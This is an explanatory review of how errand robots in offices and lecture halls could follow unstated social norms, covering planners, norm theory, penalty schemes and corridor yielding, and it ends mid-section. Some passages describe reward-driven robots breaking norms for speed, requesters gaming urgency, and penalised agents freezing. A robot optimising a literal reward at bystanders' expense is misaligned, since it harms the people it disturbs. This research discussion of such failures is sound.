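# Unstated social norms for robots running errands in offices and lecture halls

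## What an errand instruction leaves unsaid

Mobile robots now carry coffee, parcels and medicines through buildings where people work. An errand is a task, given in a few ordinary words, that sends a robot across a shared building to fetch something, deliver it or pass on a message. The instruction usually names a thing and a place. It hardly ever covers manners, since nobody would spell those out to a colleague either. People in the building still expect the robot to stay out of a meeting, or to let somebody through a door first. Unstated norms are shared expectations like these, which apply to the errand although the instruction omits them.

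In one example errand, a member of staff puts a small display adapter on a robot's tray at 10:20 and says, "Bring this adapter to Dr Lind in lecture hall 2." Dr Lind is lecturing there until 10:50. The member of staff is the requester. Anyone else the errand affects is a bystander, including Dr Lind, the students and the people in the corridor.

The instruction specifies an object, a person and a room. It leaves out the route, which may run between two people who are talking. It also doesn't specify who goes first when the robot meets someone in a doorway, whether the robot should enter the hall or hand the adapter over outside, when to deliver the adapter, or how loudly the robot may announce itself when it arrives.

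Suppose the hall is four minutes away. The fastest plan is to take the shortest corridor, enter through the hall door, drive down the aisle, stop at the lectern at 10:24 and announce a delivery through the loudspeaker. Most people would call this plan wrong, because it interrupts a lecture to deliver a small part that could have waited half an hour. Yet it follows the instruction exactly, since the adapter reaches Dr Lind in lecture hall 2. A robot that waits in the corridor and meets Dr Lind coming out at 10:50 fits the wording slightly less well, because the handover happens outside the hall.

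That judgement also depends on what the adapter is for, which the instruction omits. If the projector is dark because Dr Lind's laptop has the wrong socket, the whole room is waiting for the adapter, and the robot would be wrong to wait outside the door. So a flat rule against entering lectures would also fail. Without some sign of urgency, the sensible reading is that the adapter can wait, but the robot has to infer this from something other than the instruction.

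Software that plans from the literal goal readily breaks unstated norms. For *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach the same goal with or without breaking a norm, and gave the goals to three commercial AI models without mentioning the norms. In one kind of scene, the robot is lost and has to ask for directions. Some people are deep in conversation and another person nearby is free, but interrupting the conversation would also achieve the goal. Across all the scenes, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was that the model reached the goal but broke the norm. Results varied widely between kinds of scene. The models followed the norm 68.7% of the time in the conversation scenes and never in the scenes about washing a used dish. These results come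 from plans in a simulator, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

### From the instruction to the motion

Following an instruction through a robot can help show where a norm could enter. *OfficeMate* (Pan, Tabatabaei and colleagues, 2025) describes an office assistant built on a wheeled robot with one arm and tried out in a university's open-plan office. A microphone picks up the request and a language model turns the speech into text. The software then checks the text for trigger words, each of which starts a ready-made action. A request to go somewhere needs only one keyword, such as "kitchen", which stands for a position that someone has recorded on the robot's map. The robot estimates where it is on that map, plans a path that avoids obstacles, and drives there.

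The part of a robot that chooses which actions to take, and in what order, is the task planner. A list of trigger words is about the simplest one possible. An older office robot, CoBot, had a fuller version. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote out each of its actions with preconditions, which have to hold before the robot can act, and effects, which hold afterwards. CoBot accompanied visitors between meetings. It could tell a visitor about a laboratory only if it was at that laboratory and the visitor had not heard about it yet, and the effect was that the visitor now had. A planner strings such actions together so that the effects of one supply the preconditions of the next. (CoBot had no arms, so at a closed door it asked a person for help.)

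Preconditions determine which plans are possible. There are often several, and Rosenthal and colleagues rank them by cost. They define an expectation as a pair ⟨s, c⟩, where s describes a situation and c is the cost the planner adds each time that situation occurs. For example, the planner adds a cost when a visitor is late for a meeting or has to answer a question from the robot. The best plan has the lowest total cost.

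The adapter errand fits this scheme fairly easily. Suppose being inside a hall during a lecture carries a penalty of 100, and each minute between the request and the handover adds 1. Driving in at 10:24 gives a total of 104 and a handover at 10:50 gives 30, so the robot waits. If the lecture cannot go on without the adapter and each minute adds 10 instead, driving in gives 140 and waiting gives 300, so the robot should go in. The arithmetic is trivial once the numbers are set, but it is much less clear how to choose the penalty of 100, or how the robot could find out that a lecture is on.

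Newer task planners often replace handwritten preconditions with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, such as a plan. In the scenes of Zhao and colleagues, each model receives the view from the robot's camera, a copy of that picture with the objects numbered, the goal, and a list of permitted actions, such as speaking to a particular person, taking an object or waiting. The model returns a sequence of those actions, and the simulator carries them out and sends back a new picture, for at most three rounds. The model does not control the wheels or motors. Such models are attractive for errands because their training text almost certainly included a good deal about how people behave in lectures, which no list of trigger words contains.

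Once the task planner has chosen lecture hall 2 as the destination, the motion planner chooses the path and speed. A common method is to lay a grid over the building map and give each cell a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Walls get a prohibitively high number and open floor a low one, and the planner searches for the path with the smallest sum. Designers can raise the numbers around people. Suppose each metre of open corridor adds 1 to the sum, and the direct route to the hall is 40 metres long. If 5 of those metres pass between two people talking, and each of the 5 adds 7 instead of 1, the direct route totals 70. A 55-metre detour through open corridor has a lower total, so the planner prefers it.

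Both planners depend on cameras and laser scanners to detect people, doors and obstacles, and on an estimate of the robot's own position. CoBot estimated its position from the building's wifi by keeping many guesses about where it might be and using the best cluster of them.

The next stage, execution, is the only one bystanders see or hear, as the robot rolls along, beeps, or pauses in front of a door. According to *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, a research page from NAVER LABS Europe, a laboratory of the Korean internet company NAVER, people who met a delivery robot in an airport-like test setting found meaning in everything it did, including movements it made only to work out where it was.

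Engineers also speak of a robot's policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. CoBot's software computed a policy from the building map, giving the next move towards the destination from every place, such as driving a certain distance down the corridor or taking the next turn. More recent policies usually come from training, and one common kind of training adjusts the policy to increase a reward, a number that scores behaviour. If the reward depends only on prompt deliveries, the robot will probably drive into lectures, and better training will just make it do so more efficiently.

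### Which stage has to settle what

The gaps in the adapter instruction belong to different parts of this machinery.

| Left out of the instruction | Stage that has to settle it | What that stage needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to enter the hall | Task planner | The fact that a lecture is on, and a permitted alternative such as waiting outside |
| When to hand over the adapter | Task planner | The time the lecture ends, and some estimate of urgency |
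| Which way to go | Motion planner | Higher costs near people and in quiet areas |
| Who goes first in a doorway | Motion planner and execution | Up-to-date sensing of the other person, and a visible way of yielding |
| How loudly to announce the delivery | Execution | A volume that depends on the place |

Good behaviour at one stage does not make up for its absence at another. A well-tuned motion planner can take the robot slowly and widely around every student in lecture hall 2 while the robot is in the wrong room. Conversely, the task planner can correctly have the robot wait until 10:50, only for the motion planner to park it across the door through which two hundred people are about to leave. If neither a camera nor a timetable shows that a lecture is on, the planners cannot take the risk of disturbing it into account.

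The office assistant built by Pan and colleagues matches a keyword to a position and plans a collision-free path there, so a lecture under way at the destination could not change the plan. They note that navigation in a busy office may also require socially acceptable ways of approaching people. They also interviewed seven students and staff members who had just tried the robot. Some worried about its noise, and one about jokes at inappropriate moments. Two wanted it to suggest a break only at the right time, without distracting them. Three raised privacy, and one comment was that people might wonder whether the robot's information went back to their boss. Interviews with seven people after a single session cannot show how common such complaints would be in daily use. The complaints do concern different stages of the robot's operation. The noise comes from execution, the bad timing from the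 choice of action, and the worry about the boss from the sensors, which record people even when the robot moves faultlessly.

### Robots on errands in 2026

The best-documented office robot fleet is probably the one at 1784, NAVER's second headquarters, south of Seoul. *NAVER 1784: 1,000 Days of Innovation* (NAVER, April 2025) reports around 100 robots, all guided by a cloud system called ARC, and more than 60,000 completed deliveries of café orders, parcels, lunch boxes and personal items. *Naver's "Rookie," the Robot That Traveled 1,784 Miles* (Lee, 2026) reports that employees had used the service about 80,000 times by August 2026 and that the robots were going to meeting rooms as well as workspaces. NAVER had suspended the service for July and August to prepare for a successor model, Rookie 2. *네이버에서 커피 배달하는 로봇⋯진화형 '루키2' 순차 투입* (정, 2026) reports that the company planned to introduce it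 in stages from September.

Rookie 2 works out its position with its own sensors, where the first Rookie relied on the cloud. NAVER wants it to run in buildings that have no special equipment for robots, which makes the social side harder. At 1784, the robots have their own lift, the Roboport, so they don't compete with people for space in lifts. Ordinary buildings have no robot-only lift, which is why NAVER LABS Europe studies robots that share lifts with people. NAVER is already moving beyond 1784, and in July 2026 it supplied Rookie to Tokyo Midtown Yaesu, a mixed-use tower where, according to Lee, the robots have to use the freight lifts.

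Diligent Robotics (2026) began rolling out Moxi 2.0, a robot that carries supplies and medicines, in American hospitals on 17 August, after five years of operation in more than 25 hospitals. In The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the company's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, says the first model "often had to move conservatively" in hallways full of fast-moving people, doors and carts. The new model is supposed to move more confidently and stay just as safe, but nurses in the hallway may not experience the change as an improvement.

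Universities also have delivery robots. *Robot.com and Grubhub Expand Autonomous Delivery to 10 New Campuses*, a Robot.com release of 23 September 2026, concerns orders placed through the food-ordering company Grubhub. Taking lunch to a student who is waiting for it raises fewer difficulties than taking an adapter to a lecturer who is in the middle of a sentence.

The figures these operators publish are mostly counts of deliveries. Children's Hospital Los Angeles, for instance, credits Moxi with more than 40,000 deliveries and over 16,000 hours of saved staff time. A delivery would count the same whether the robot waited outside the door or rolled straight in. NAVER adds that its users are highly satisfied, but these are presumably the people who ordered the coffee, not the others in the meeting it interrupted.

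Any errand therefore raises three questions. The first is which norm applies in this hall at this moment, and whose expectation it is. The second is how the robot can learn about the norm when nobody has mentioned it and the only evidence may be a voice behind a closed door. The third is how anyone can tell that the robot broke a norm in bringing Dr Lind the adapter if the delivery itself succeeded.

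## Norms, rules and preferences, and whose they are

A student who turns up at lecture hall 2 with a parcel for Dr Lind will normally wait outside. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analysed what lies behind this kind of behaviour in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Her definition concerns a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

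1. They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
2. They prefer to follow R in S, on condition that they believe (a) that enough of P follows it and (b) that enough of P expects them to follow it.

For some people (b) is not enough. They comply only if they also believe that the others want them to and might reward or punish them.

The account depends mostly on the word "condition". The student waits because she has seen others wait and thinks the people inside expect her to. If she learned that visitors wander in and out of Dr Lind's lectures and nobody minds, she would probably walk in too.

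Bicchieri adds that S has to be a mixed-motive situation, in which people's interests partly clash although all of them could gain from restraint. Her standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two lecturers in neighbouring halls sometimes need equipment from each other. If both wait for a break, each gets 3 points. If both walk in without waiting, each gets 1. If only one walks in, that lecturer gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each gets one point more by walking in, whatever the other does, so two purely selfish lecturers end up with 1 each. A norm changes their preferences. A lecturer who follows it most prefers that both wait, then that both walk in, then to be the only one who walks in, and last to be the only one who waits. With these preferences, each does best by matching the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. This explains why a norm can collapse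 quickly once people see others breaking it.

A robot has no such preferences of its own. For its designers, a norm is a fact about what other people do and expect, and cameras record what people do much better than what they expect. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm in a form closer to something a machine could store, as an instruction to do or avoid action A in context C that enough members of the community both follow and demand of each other.

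### Conventions, rules, preferences and safety

The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity R is a convention in a population if the following is common knowledge there, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Everyone conforms to R and expects the others to. They rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way. Each wants everyone to conform to R as long as at least all but one do. And each would want the same of some rival regularity R′, had that one caught on instead. The last clause makes conventions arbitrary. (Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.)

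Following a convention requires no sacrifice. If everyone in a corridor keeps right, walking on the left only causes collisions. The student outside the lecture hall, by contrast, gives up half an hour to follow a norm. Conventions and norms are also easy to confuse with several other things that affect an errand.

| Kind | What sustains it | When it lapses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norm | Others comply and expect compliance | Enough people stop doing either | Not walking in on a lecture |
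| Convention | Everyone gains by matching the others | People settle on another solution | Keeping right in a corridor |
| Codified rule | The authority that issued it | The authority withdraws it | No deliveries after 18:00 |
| Personal preference | One person's wishes | That person changes their mind | Dr Lind likes handovers in the corridor |
| Safety requirement | The possibility of injury | The hazard disappears | Stopping before hitting someone |

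A common preference is a norm only if people demand it of each other. Malle and colleagues point out that many people take milk in their coffee but don't demand that others do, while they do demand that others queue for it. Codified rules can forbid good manners. Lena Fiedler notes in *What's appropriate?!* that traffic regulations for autonomous robots reserve sound signals for warnings, so a robot on the street may not say hello without a special permit.

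Real cases tend to fall under more than one of these headings. Keeping to one side of a corridor starts as a convention. But a robot carrying a tray of coffee on the wrong side makes everyone else step around it, and Bicchieri argues that conventions tend to become norms when breaking them burdens other people. In an empty corridor at night, there may be no convention or norm to break. The choice of side is arbitrary, so the robot cannot work out from general reasoning which side a particular building uses.

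A fire door must stay shut under both a codified rule and a safety requirement. If staff wedge it open with a chair on a hot afternoon, and everyone expects the next person to leave the chair alone, leaving the door open could be a social norm by Bicchieri's test. But fire spreads through an open door whatever people expect, so the safety requirement still applies. A robot policy trained on how people treat that door would wrongly learn to leave it open.

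Suppose next that Dr Lind welcomes interruptions. This personal preference removes one reason for the robot to stay out, but the students may have come to hear a lecture without a robot in it. Norms hold relative to a population, though, and the population can be small. If the whole class has got used to people dropping in and nobody expects otherwise, the usual norm doesn't hold in that room. The robot would therefore need to know what the class expects as well as what Dr Lind prefers.

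The quiet zone that nobody observes is probably the hardest of these cases. Bicchieri allows a norm to exist without being followed, so there may still be one here if most people in the zone would gladly keep quiet provided the others did. If they stopped caring years ago, only the sign remains. A microphone would record the same noise in both cases, and only asking people could distinguish them. Lewis's definition rules out a convention here, since hardly anyone conforms. Critics such as Margaret Gilbert think that is too strict, because there can be a convention of sending thank-you notes that few people still observe. An errand robot should turn its loudspeaker down anyway, since this would hardly affect its work.

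### The same act in another room

A robot can announce "Your coffee is here" in a kitchen without bothering anyone, but the same announcement at the same volume will annoy everyone in a library. Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. This figure comes from preliminary research and presumably depends on how finely one words a norm. Agreement also fell quickly across the eight leading norms for the scenes, from 94% prevalence for the most common to 21% for the eighth.

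The norms a robot should follow depend on the room, the time, the event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role. Different norms can apply in lecture hall 2 at 10:24 and at 10:55. Malle and colleagues describe two ways a machine could handle this. It could first decide what kind of scene it is in and then load the norms for that scene, or it could let single features trigger norms, so that someone giving a speech triggers "keep quiet" wherever it happens. The second method would help at a retirement party in the kitchen, where a robot that had only labelled the room a kitchen would announce the coffee during the toast. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, built something closer to the first method. They took Pepper, a humanoid robot, through different places, and it learned to recognise each one and asked a human partner which norms applied there.

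### Constraint or penalty

Once a robot has a norm, its planner has to do something with it. The strictest option is a hard constraint: the planner discards every plan that breaks the norm and picks the cheapest of those left. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, offer a notation for this. A norm applies a qualifier, such as *must*, *must-not* or *before*, to statements that link a role, an action and an object or second role. In their style, the lecture norm might be

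before((lecturer, finishes, lecture), (courier, enters, hall)).

A separate mapping, called a grounding, links "courier" to the robot and "hall" to lecture hall 2, so the same norm can apply in another building.

Constraints are predictable and fairly easy to check, but they can make the planner discard the only useful plan, as in the case of the dark projector. They can also clash. If the robot must not enter the hall, must not block the corridor and has nowhere else to stand, no plan is left.

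The alternative is to penalize violations. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) adds a second reward function to the one for the task, and it deducts a fixed amount whenever an action violates the norms in force. This lets the robot break a norm for a good reason, but also for a bad one, because any large enough gain in task reward outweighs the penalty. In the adapter example, entering the lecture incurred a penalty of 100 and saved 26 minutes, so the robot enters if each minute of delay deducts more than 100/26, or about 3.85, from the task reward. A requester who marks every errand as urgent, at 4 per minute, can therefore make the robot interrupt lectures.

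A fixed deduction also penalizes slipping in at the back as much as announcing a delivery at the lectern. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) instead grades penalties on a three-point scale for a simulated self-driving car, so that the car can commit a minor breach when the stakes are high without treating all breaches alike. The paper proposes that, in practice, experts in ethics and traffic regulation would set the numbers. It is hard to say who the equivalent experts would be for lecture halls. Ordinary language may offer a start, since Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to rank phrases from "frowned upon" to "forbidden".

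Penalties can also fail when an agent has to learn from them. *NormGym* (2026) tested small neural networks that learned by trial and error. They earned 10 points for each advance towards the goal and lost 0.1 per step, 20 for breaking an unstated norm and 5 for a collision. Without the norm and collision penalties, one network completed the task in 100% of trials on the layout it had trained on, but it also followed the norm in only 6.7%. With the penalties, it completed the task in only 10.7% of trials and did so while following the norm in 8.0%. This may be because the networks often just waited. The comparison cannot separate the effects of the two penalties, and a planner that already knew the norm would not face the same problem. Still, the result suggests that a large penalty may teach a robot to stand still instead of following the norm.

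*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent estimates each action's violations and reward separately. It considers only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest reward. This solves the problem of clashing constraints, since some action always has the fewest violations. It also prevents a requester from justifying an avoidable interruption with a higher reward. But the method still fails in the case of the dark projector, because the agent won't commit an avoidable violation however long the lecture is delayed. Writing the exception into the norm itself solves this, because entering a stalled lecture with the missing adapter then doesn't count as a violation. People seem to think of norms this way too. Bicchieri remarks that almost every norm has socially acceptable exceptions.

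### Whose norm counts

Whichever method the planner uses, someone has to decide whose expectations go into it. The requester rates the service and gains from speed, while bystanders are disturbed and usually can't tell the robot anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises the sociologist James Coleman's view that norms arise in this kind of situation, where an activity affects other people and whoever carries it out doesn't bear the consequences.

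Suppose a delivery at the lectern distracts each of 200 people in the hall for half a minute. Together they lose 100 person-minutes, while the person who requested the adapter saves 26 minutes. The requester's own tally would include none of those 100 minutes. Counting them would be one way to justify the penalty of 100, though adding up minutes across people is open to dispute.

Much work on helpful machines aims to infer a user's implicit preferences, or what the user wants but hasn't said. A robot running an errand also needs to know the norms that protect other people, such as students in a lecture, and more ratings from the same requester would not supply those. A good enough inference would pick up a decent requester's concern for the students, but only to the degree that the requester has it. Bicchieri observes that norms operate mainly among strangers and that benevolence tends to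 weaken with social distance, and a requester on the fourth floor may never meet the people in hall 2.

If the students knew who had sent the robot and complained, shame might make that person more considerate. They could ask a human courier who the sender was. With a shared robot, they are more likely to blame the robot or whoever runs the building. The robot therefore needs evidence directly from bystanders, or norms that somebody has collected on their behalf.

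### Should robots follow human norms at all?

Malle and colleagues start from the claim that no human community can exist without norms, and conclude that robots entering human societies must conform to them. Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rely on norms to live and work together. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* lists what norms provide: guidance, predictability and coordination.
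2. A building in which robots run errands is a mixed community with the same needs.
3. A robot that ignores norms disturbs people and makes itself hard to predict.
4. The norms that people already share are the ones they will apply to robots.
5. So robots should follow human norms.

The third step has some experimental support. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* notes that people in earlier experiments viewed norm-following robots more favourably, although each experiment covered only a specific scenario. The fourth step matters most, because the first three show only that robots should follow some norms, not which ones.

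The evidence on whether human norms transfer to robots is mixed. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) staged encounters between a robot and a customer, with each either polite or rude. People generally disliked the rude robot, but found its behaviour fairer and more justifiable if the customer had been rude first. This looks like an ordinary human norm of reciprocity applied to a robot. But in experiments described in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), de Graaf and Malle had people rate the same behaviours in a human and in a robot, and people judged some alike and others differently. According to Tech4Future, Malle also found in 2015 that people expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for the good of many.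 That dilemma is very different from running an errand, but the finding is still evidence against assuming that every norm transfers.

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) concludes that people won't necessarily react well to robots that copy human norms. It recommends finding robot behaviours that people respond to consistently and building a standard set of human-robot norms from them. On errands, for example, people may come to expect robots to wait longer and give way more often than a colleague would. A human courier who stood outside a lecture for 26 minutes would look odd and waste time, but a robot can wait without getting bored.

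Bicchieri's definition, however, requires people to believe that others follow the rule. That belief normally comes from watching them do so over a long period, and few people have watched robots for long. A robot-specific norm can't guide the first robots in a building, because it has to develop from their behaviour. Human norms are therefore the better default for now. Designers can depart from them where a robot clearly differs from a person, as long as all the robots in the building depart in the same way.

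Cultural differences make it harder to choose a default for robots. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends that robots comply with social norms and fit the cultural context, and reports that cultural norms in robotics need more research. The distance people keep from each other varies between cultures, and Bicchieri notes that they resent anyone who breaches it. A robot can follow the local norm only where there is one, and there may be none in a university corridor used by people from twenty countries.

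Some norms do not deserve to be followed. A norm can survive even when most people privately dislike it, because each person mistakes the others' compliance for approval, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. A robot that also complied would make the norm look more widely approved than it is. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, warn that robots trained to imitate human navigation can reproduce discrimination, and propose that robots keep checking their decisions for systematic bias after deployment and correct any they find. Fiedler objects to a single set of norms chosen by designers because it favours some group, and to tailoring behaviour to each person because it invites stereotypes. Her example is a robot that speaks German to elderly women but assumes that a person of colour speaks English. She would prefer robots that behave justly, but admits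 that there is no final answer to what this means.

A robot that learns from people to wait outside a lecture or turn down its loudspeaker is unlikely to copy an injustice. The risk is greater with norms about whose time matters. If a department's staff interrupt junior researchers freely but never disturb a professor, a robot that learns from them will do the same. The junior researchers are used to being interrupted and may never complain.

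## Who goes first in corridors, doorways and lifts

A robot carrying Dr Lind's adapter to lecture hall 2 will meet people in places too narrow for both of them. Yielding means letting the other go first, and making this clear early enough for them to notice. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a test at a narrow doorway, where the robot has to wait outside if the person gets there first.

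A robot can avoid collisions without yielding to anyone. It can speed up and slip through a door just ahead of someone, or drive down the middle of a corridor until people flatten themselves against the wall. Moving slowly isn't yielding either, since a robot that goes through a doorway at half speed occupies it for twice as long. Even a full stop can be ambiguous. *Walking with Robots* (2026) points out that when a self-driving car stops in the road, it may be unclear whether it is yielding to anyone. At a door, a robot can reduce the ambiguity by waiting to one side until the person has come through, as the planner in *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021) makes it do.

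### Distances, forces and costs

Roboticists took most of their terms for distance from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he divided the space around a person into four zones.

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Talking with friends |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.6 m | Dealing with colleagues and strangers |
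| Public | Over 3.6 m | Addressing an audience |

People walking past each other in a corridor routinely come closer than 1.2 metres without minding. Designers often treat that distance, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone, as the limit of personal space, the area around a person that others can't enter without causing discomfort. Hall based his figures mostly on middle-class Americans from the north-east, and largely on people in conversation.

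Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár turned the habit of keeping one's distance into mechanics in 1995. Their social force model treats walkers as if forces were pushing them around. In a simplified form, a walker's acceleration is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σⱼ A·exp(−dⱼ/B)·nⱼ + (similar terms for walls)

The first term pulls the walker towards their preferred velocity, which has speed v₀ and direction e, towards their goal. Their current velocity is v, and τ is the time they take to correct a difference between the two. The sum adds a push from every other person j. The push acts along nⱼ, the direction from j to the walker, and fades as the gap dⱼ grows. A sets its strength and B sets how quickly it fades. A robot can use the model to predict how people will walk, or to steer itself.

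A motion planner that searches a grid needs costs instead of forces. A typical choice is a hill of cost centred on the person:

c(x, y) = C·exp(−(x²/2σₓ² + y²/2σᵧ²))

The distance x runs along the person's walking direction and y runs sideways, while σₓ and σᵧ set how far the hill extends in those directions. With C = 10, σₓ = 1 metre and σᵧ = 0.5 metres, the penalty for driving through a cell is about 6.1 one metre in front of the person and about 1.4 one metre to the side. Designers often stretch the hill further in front of the person than behind, because a walking person will soon occupy the space ahead.

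Both formulas keep the robot away from people, but neither has a term for whose turn it is, so the order in which the robot and the person pass is a by-product of the calculation.

### A corridor 1.6 metres wide

*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic widths for a delivery robot that Woven by Toyota built for blocks of flats. The corridor is 1.6 metres wide, the robot takes up 0.65 metres and a walker needs about 0.7. That leaves about 0.25 metres in total for the gaps between the walls, robot and walker.

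If the robot drives down the middle, it leaves 0.475 metres on each side and nobody can get past. If it moves to 0.1 metres from the wall, 0.85 metres are free and the walker fits with 0.15 metres to spare. Even if the robot and the walker scraped along opposite walls, their centres would be only 0.925 metres apart. A hard constraint to stay 1.2 metres from people would therefore rule out every pass in this corridor.

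The robot can keep rolling along the wall, pull aside and stop, or wait somewhere wider until the corridor is free. Rolling along the wall works for a single walker if the robot moves over in time. Stopping is probably kinder to someone unsteady on their feet. For a person with a 0.9-metre trolley, the robot should wait at the end of the corridor, because the person would have only 5 centimetres to spare even if the robot touched the wall. If the narrow stretch is 20 metres long, a person moving at 1.3 metres per second needs about 15 seconds to get through, while the robot needs 50 at its normal 0.4. The robot therefore waits 15 seconds if the person goes first, while the person waits 50 if the robot does. This is a good reason for slow robots to yield, whether or not people outrank machines.

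The robot also has to start moving aside early. Moving from the middle of the corridor to 0.1 metres from the wall means going 0.375 metres sideways, which takes 1.9 seconds at this robot's top sideways speed of 0.2 metres per second. The robot and the walker approach each other at 1.7 metres per second, so the robot must start when they are at least 3.2 metres apart. If it waits until the person is 1.2 metres away, it has only 0.7 seconds to move aside.

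Shiba and colleagues found that people want a much larger margin than this. In early trials, swerving at 2 or 4 metres felt abrupt and less safe. Participants in a ten-person pilot found 6 metres uncomfortably close, and some found 10 metres confusing, so the team settled on 8. When a person comes within that distance, the planner adds a penalty of 0.5 − 0.5(v·d) to every step, where v is the direction of the lane along the wall and d is the direction of the step. The penalty is 0 for driving with the lane, 0.5 for crossing it and 1 for driving against it.

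In the main study, 42 employees of the company walked towards the robot in a mock-up corridor. The robot either moved aside at 8 metres, stopped at 1.2 metres, slowed down at 1.2 metres, or kept its speed and dodged at the last moment. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the early move 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly higher than the alternatives. They also found it more polite than slowing down or keeping speed, but not significantly more polite than stopping. They did not reach the other end any faster when the robot moved aside early. The early move also left the robot 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the other behaviours did, so the ratings may partly reflect the extra room. At a blind corner, where nobody could see 8 metres ahead, no behaviour was clearly best.

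Stopping works better when paths cross than in corridors. In *Be a Robot! Robot Navigation Patterns in a Path Crossing Scenario*, participants steered a robot while a person crossed its path, and they preferred to drive straight on and stop if a collision seemed likely. This fits the corridor result, because a robot that stops before a crossing leaves the person's path free, while one that stops in a narrow corridor is still in the way.

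### When caution blocks the way

Making a robot more cautious doesn't necessarily make it more considerate, as the social force model shows. Suppose the robot meets someone standing in the middle of the narrow corridor. With a preferred speed of 1 metre per second and τ = 0.5 seconds, the pull on a stationary robot is 2 m/s². With A = 10 m/s² and B = 0.5 metres, the push from the person cancels this pull at a gap of 0.8 metres, and the robot stops there. If a designer raises A to 50 m/s², the robot stops at 1.6 metres instead, but it is still in the middle of the corridor, where nobody can get past it.

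Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a more general version of this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. A planner's predictions of where people will be become less certain the further ahead they go. In a crowd, the areas where someone might be soon cover every route, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops or dodges unnecessarily. Trautman and Krause blamed the practice of predicting each person's movement separately, as if nobody would make room for the robot. People usually do make room, and a planner that allows for this can find a way through, but it relies on bystanders to do some of the yielding.

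Sharma and How (2024), in *Look Before You Leap*, tackle a narrower case, in which a fast robot is stuck behind a slow walker. Their planner picks the trajectory with the lowest value of

J = c₁·D² + c₂·p + c₃·ρ

where D is the distance still left to the goal at the end of the planned stretch, p the risk of hitting walls or people the robot can see, and ρ the risk from people it can't see, such as someone hidden behind the slow walker and coming the other way. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ are set by hand. To calculate ρ, the planner looks at the average of the worst outcomes and counts only the part above a threshold. Overtaking at full speed makes ρ large. Edging out to look first makes it smaller, because the robot can then see the space it is about to enter. The cheapest plan is therefore to peek and then either pass or drop back.

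Sharma and How compared this "peek-and-pass" planner with three others in simulated hallways 25, 50 and 100 metres long, with people moving at up to 3.5 metres per second. In the shortest hallway, the arrival times of all four planners were within each other's error bars. The new planner's lead grew at 50 metres and was clear at 100. It generally made people change course less often than the others did, except in a few runs where the robot failed to overtake, merged back in and held up the people behind it. It entered people's personal space, defined as only 0.5 metres, slightly more often than one of the other planners did. Such intrusions are hard to avoid when overtaking in a hallway.

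Sharma and How also tested the robot with peeking switched off. Once people walked at about 1.25 metres per second, the region where the walker ahead might go filled the whole width of the corridor, and the robot stopped trying to pass, a small-scale example of the freezing problem. Even with peeking, the robot dodged needlessly when someone fast came up behind it, which they consider unacceptable in a hospital.

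The simulated robot could reach 3 metres per second, a running pace. An errand robot that travels at 0.4 metres per second will rarely need to overtake anyone, and will more often have to deal with people coming towards it. No bystanders rated the overtaking manoeuvre, and someone who hears a robot pull out behind them may not care that it checked for space first.

### Which side, and how people can tell

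Robots in a university building had the same problem as two people who meet and step aside the same way, according to *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018). To study it, the researchers built a hallway 1.85 metres wide out of office furniture and gave the robot turn signals. The robot always moved to its left, against the habit of passing on the right, and only when the person was 2.75 metres away, so anyone who ignored the signal would get in its way.

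Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, report that later experiments found fewer conflicts when a robot showed its direction by gaze than by turn signals, and fewer still when it used gestures. They tested how much such signals matter compared with speed and keeping to the right, using Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. In one video, Spot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 metres per second and pointed its arm where it was going. The pointing was meant to let an onlooker confidently infer where it was heading. In each of three other videos, Spot differed in one way. It didn't keep to the right, walked at 1.3 metres per second, or didn't point.

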